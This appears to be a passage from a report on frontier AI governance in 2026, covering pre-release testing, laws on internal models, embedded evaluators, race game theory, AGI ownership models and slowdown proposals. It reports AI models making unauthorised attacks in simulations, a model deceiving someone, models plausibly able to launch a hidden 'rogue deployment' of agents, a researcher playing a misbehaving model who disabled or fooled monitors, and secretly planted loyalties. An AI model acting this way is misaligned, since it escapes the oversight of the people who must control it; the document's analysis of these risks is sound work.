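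Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). This was the first time it had bypassed the institute. The model was initially available only to American organisations, and Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access, so the decision may not have been entirely its own. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* adds that the company had paused some outside cyber evaluations after the summer's incidents. UK AISI had access by October, when its follow-up included Mythos 5.1.

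Even when testers get access in time, they cannot block a release. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that, in simulations with the model's classifiers off, it made unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI released the model anyway, and UK AISI published the findings more than three weeks later.

### What the law requires for internal models

The European Union's AI Act mostly covers models placed on the European market. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers that adopt the voluntary code accompanying the act also agree to consider risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the act generally doesn't cover models that a company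 uses only internally, and it exempts military and national security uses.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot get these summaries through a records request, but the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

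The duty to send summaries applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would not cover Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue. The law also defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Jared Kaplan has written that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. If his totals include every stage of training, much of the law may not apply to those models, though Anthropic could still choose to follow it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned in six and a half minutes at October's rate.

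California's law would probably not have required a report of the July incident, because Mythos 5 hurt nobody and deceived someone other than its developer. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The US government's voluntary early access also does not cover models that a company never releases.

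### Evaluators inside the labs

The law does little about internal models, so outsiders depend on what companies let them see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as employees. Testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late to catch problems during development and cannot show whether the company monitors all its internal uses.

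Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the models plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from a determined investigation. The *Progress Report* (2026) also describes how a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

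Anthropic made this kind of access a continuing arrangement in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and other companies had signed a White House accord promising to use independent auditors or evaluators.

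SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, though a bank cannot remove those supervisors. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's decision to end METR's check of its compute allocation partway through supports this objection.

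METR has still published findings that were probably unwelcome to Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. METR is therefore useful for finding problems that Anthropic is willing to make public. If Anthropic built AGI and wanted to hide it, METR's staff might be the first outsiders to suspect it, but the company could end their access before they learned enough to tell anyone.

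## One project or several: racing and the concentration of power

A builder's caution depends on its rivals as well as on its owners and inspectors. If Anthropic were one month ahead of OpenAI, it could lose the lead by spending two extra months on safety tests, but it would give up much less by running the same tests if it were a year ahead or had no rivals. This is the main argument for having fewer AGI projects, or only one. The main argument against is that a single project might be impossible to restrain once it had AGI.

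### A race between two builders

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, treats the race as a game between two countries. Each country either develops AGI carefully or hurries by cutting back on safety. The country that builds AGI first gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one hurries, the careful country's chance drops to *x*. If either hurries, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, war and losing control of the AGI.

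Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 10. Two careful countries can each expect 60. A country that hurries alone can expect

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 10 = 74

The table gives both countries' expected payoffs, with country 1's first.

| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| Country 1 hurries | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual caution (worth 60) to mutual haste (worth 50), but each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry.

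Hurrying gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 24 here, before subtracting *c*. The dilemma exists whenever that gain is larger than *c*. If *c* rises to 30, hurrying alone yields only 54, and neither country wants to hurry first. However, a country that expects its rival to hurry should still hurry, because it would get 30 instead of 6.

In that case, caution is the better choice only for a country that is more than 80 per cent sure its rival will be careful (24 divided by 30). So even two countries that fear a disaster more than they fear losing need good evidence that the other will be careful. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise ways to verify what a rival is doing.

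Their result depends on the assumption that *c* is the same whether one country hurries or both do, so joining a rival who is already hurrying adds no danger. If a second careless project raised *c* by more than 24, the best response to a hurrying rival would be to stay careful. Abraham and colleagues accept that changing this assumption could change the game.

Countries in a prisoner's dilemma can also remain careful if they choose repeatedly and can punish each other. Suppose the cost is again 10, and each country promises to be careful until the other hurries, and then to hurry for good. A country that breaks the deal expects 74 if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, and 50 if it does not. If we ignore any income along the way, cheating is worthwhile only if AGI has more than a 42 per cent chance of arriving before the rival reacts.

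This makes secret research inside a lab a serious problem. Competitors can't see what a lab does with its unreleased models, and automated research leaves them less time to find out. Evaluators in every lab, like those METR has placed at Anthropic, would detect cheating sooner. Companies also have one advantage over the countries in the RAND model, because a government can enforce a deal between them.

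### More than two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) developed an earlier model in *Racing to the Precipice*, with any number of teams, *n*. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. The number *e* measures enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

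If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*en*)

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams or more enmity make a disaster more likely. A higher *μ* makes it less likely, because cutting corners then matters less than skill. The table uses the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* with *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1.

| What teams know about capability | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
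|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Their own only | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

The percentages mean little on their own, since they depend on the values chosen for *μ* and *e*. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only the weaker teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

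Knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team is only as careful as it can be without losing its lead. Today's labs are nearly in this situation, because independent testers rank their public models within days of release and the top three developers' scores are close.

This can be reconciled with RAND's emphasis on verification because the two models concern different information. Knowing that a rival is taking precautions helps, but knowing that the rival is close behind can do harm. Ideally, an inspector would confirm a lab's precautions without revealing how good its models are. METR's report on Anthropic was less helpful for this purpose because it hid the lab's methods but revealed to competitors how fast Anthropic was improving.

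Neither model includes any commercial reward for being safe. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that there is one, and calls the result a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He has an obvious interest in this account, though he accepts that there is also commercial pressure to cut corners.

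### Who would own a single or joint project

Governments that wanted fewer builders would have to decide who owned the remaining ones. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a company that stays in private hands but sells shares to people and governments worldwide. He compares it with a national project like the Manhattan Project and with two kinds of international project. One would copy CERN, the physics laboratory that its member states run together. The other would copy Intelsat, a consortium through which governments jointly owned a satellite network.

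| Model | Owners | Source of money | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | Taxes | Could develop AGI quickly | Excludes the rest of the world; concentrates power in a security state |
| CERN for AGI | Member states | Taxes | Fairer between countries; great powers might accept it | Slow to set up; hard to keep secrets with staff from many countries |
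| Intelsat for AGI | Member states, with votes roughly in line with their investment | Mostly member states | Pays a return; may seem more legitimate than a foreign company | Needs a treaty; no private investors to resist a seizure |
| Open global investment | Private and public investors worldwide | Investors | Uses existing company law; close to how labs already work | Home country gets most of the tax and can restrict exports; poor people own little |

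In Bostrom's example, an American company he calls AGI Corp has three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but the others might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common rules for AI. No country could hold more than perhaps 20 per cent of the company. The US government could still regulate AGI Corp or halt its research, but would promise not to nationalise it. To make a seizure harder, the company could put data centres abroad, and its American ones could be built to run only while enough other countries kept sending coded approval.

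Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project owned only by Americans, in equal shares, would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Share ownership worldwide is slightly less unequal, at an estimated 0.90 to 0.92.

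This comparison works better for profits than for control. If founders held 1 per cent of AGI Corp as shares with 1,000 votes and everyone else had one vote per share, the founders would cast 91 per cent of the votes. Anthropic moved closer to Bostrom's model with its share sale in November, because the public can now buy its shares, but the founders kept just over half of the general votes.

Bostrom also hopes that foreign governments and wealthy people with shares in AGI Corp would have less reason to race against or sabotage it. He admits that this would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects. Wide ownership could also make it harder to slow the company's research. Bostrom wants influential people to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation, but they would also lose money if a government stopped the research for a year.

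None of the four models would prevent competing projects. The Soviet Union and its allies responded to Intelsat by creating their own network, Intersputnik. To have only one project in the world, countries would also have to agree to ban the others, which Bostrom considers a remote prospect. He does not take a position on whether there should be one AGI company or several.

### The case against a single Western project

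Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively concludes that merging Western projects into one would do more harm than good. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but Forethought thinks the benefit could be small because governments could limit that racing with regulation and companies sometimes compete to look safer.

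The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. A merged project would have all the American developers' chips, so it might get far enough ahead to slow down safely later. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Merging could also bring bureaucracy and fewer new ideas. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause when it mattered most.

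It is also unclear whether a merged project would be better protected against theft. It would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the intelligence agencies, but foreign spies would try harder to break in.

Forethought is most worried about the concentration of power. When several companies compete to sell their best models, the rest of society gets to use them. A single project could keep its best model to itself without losing customers. A government could require the project to let other firms adapt and sell its models, but Forethought points out that a policy is easier to reverse than competition.

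The note explains the dangers of centralising better than it shows how likely they are, and Forethought says it is very uncertain. Its best guess depends on two judgements, that China would respond strongly and that governments could regulate several companies well. China's probable response is a good reason to doubt the case for a merger. The US government's record in 2026 gives less support to the second judgement, because its controls mostly covered releases and did not restrict research inside the labs.

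### Who could use AGI to seize power

People who try to seize power usually need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the state running. AGI could do much of this work, including intelligence analysis, propaganda and policing, so it would matter less if people refused to do it.

A head of government in charge of the only AGI project could misuse it most easily, because a government already has an army and can keep the project secret. In a democracy, courts, legislators and voters could still object if they knew what was happening. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project and that Vice-President Harry Truman learned about it only after President Roosevelt died. A Chinese state project would face even fewer checks, since China has no independent courts or competitive national elections.

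A company has no army, so it would have to seize power less directly. One danger is a secret loyalty, where someone trains a model to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. If a government then used the model to run weapons or write security software, whoever planted the loyalty might gain control of those systems. With several AGI companies, more outsiders have the skill to find a secret loyalty and a reason to expose it.

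SpaceX and Meta have the weakest internal checks, because a single person controls each company. SpaceX also operates rockets and satellites that the US military relies on. At Anthropic, the founders and the trust share control, so a chief executive trying to seize power would need more accomplices or have to act in secret. OpenAI's foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but it would have to discover such a plot first.

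The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 shows how separate companies can restrain a government. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. A laboratory inside the Pentagon would find it much harder to refuse. But competition weakened the refusal, because the Pentagon could look for a supplier with fewer limits.

Several companies are a good check on one another only while they are close in capability. If automated research put one lab a year ahead, it might have AGI while its competitors had nothing to match it. But in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a small lead makes the leader careless about safety. Keeping several builders would therefore be safest if they were close in capability and something other than their own restraint limited their speed.

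### The 2026 attempts at a joint slowdown

Some of the people building AI asked for such a limit in July 2026. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatories when it came out on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the number later reached 1,171. The signatories wanted the option of a pause, not an immediate one, because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

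Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to help make it common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. In RAND's terms, that could help if the labs already feared a disaster more than losing and were racing only because they distrusted each other, but signatures would not change their behaviour if they still gained more by hurrying.

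*Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (Chen, 2026) reported on Amodei's first essay on 12 September. Amodei wanted companies to give evaluators access similar to employees', and democratic governments to work with the industry on the pace of development. He also wanted the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act.

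Later that month, six companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Little in the accord would slow development, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

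In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would go much further. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer.

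A law could solve the prisoner's dilemma between American labs, since none would have to trust the others to wait. It would not bind Chinese developers, who are about seven months behind. If each 90-day wait set the American labs back a full 90 days, China would catch up during the third. The labs would lose less time than that because they could keep working with their older models, but repeated waits would still reduce their lead. Amodei himself calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

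David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that protect it from competition. Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model at the time, so a rule that slowed everyone equally would help it stay ahead. Audits that Anthropic could easily afford might also be a serious expense for a start-up. But the wait and the power to block training would most restrict the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits on the same day. This makes it less likely that the plan favours Anthropic alone, but all three could still benefit while newcomers lose out.

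Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already raised a similar concern about Amodei's September essay. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the company winning the race decide how to slow it. Unlike Sacks's objection, which is a reason to reject Amodei's plan, Karpf's is a reason for someone else to write the rules.

Congress could partly answer both objections by writing the law itself and applying it only to the largest developers, as California does with some of its rules. That did not look likely at the start of December. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic.
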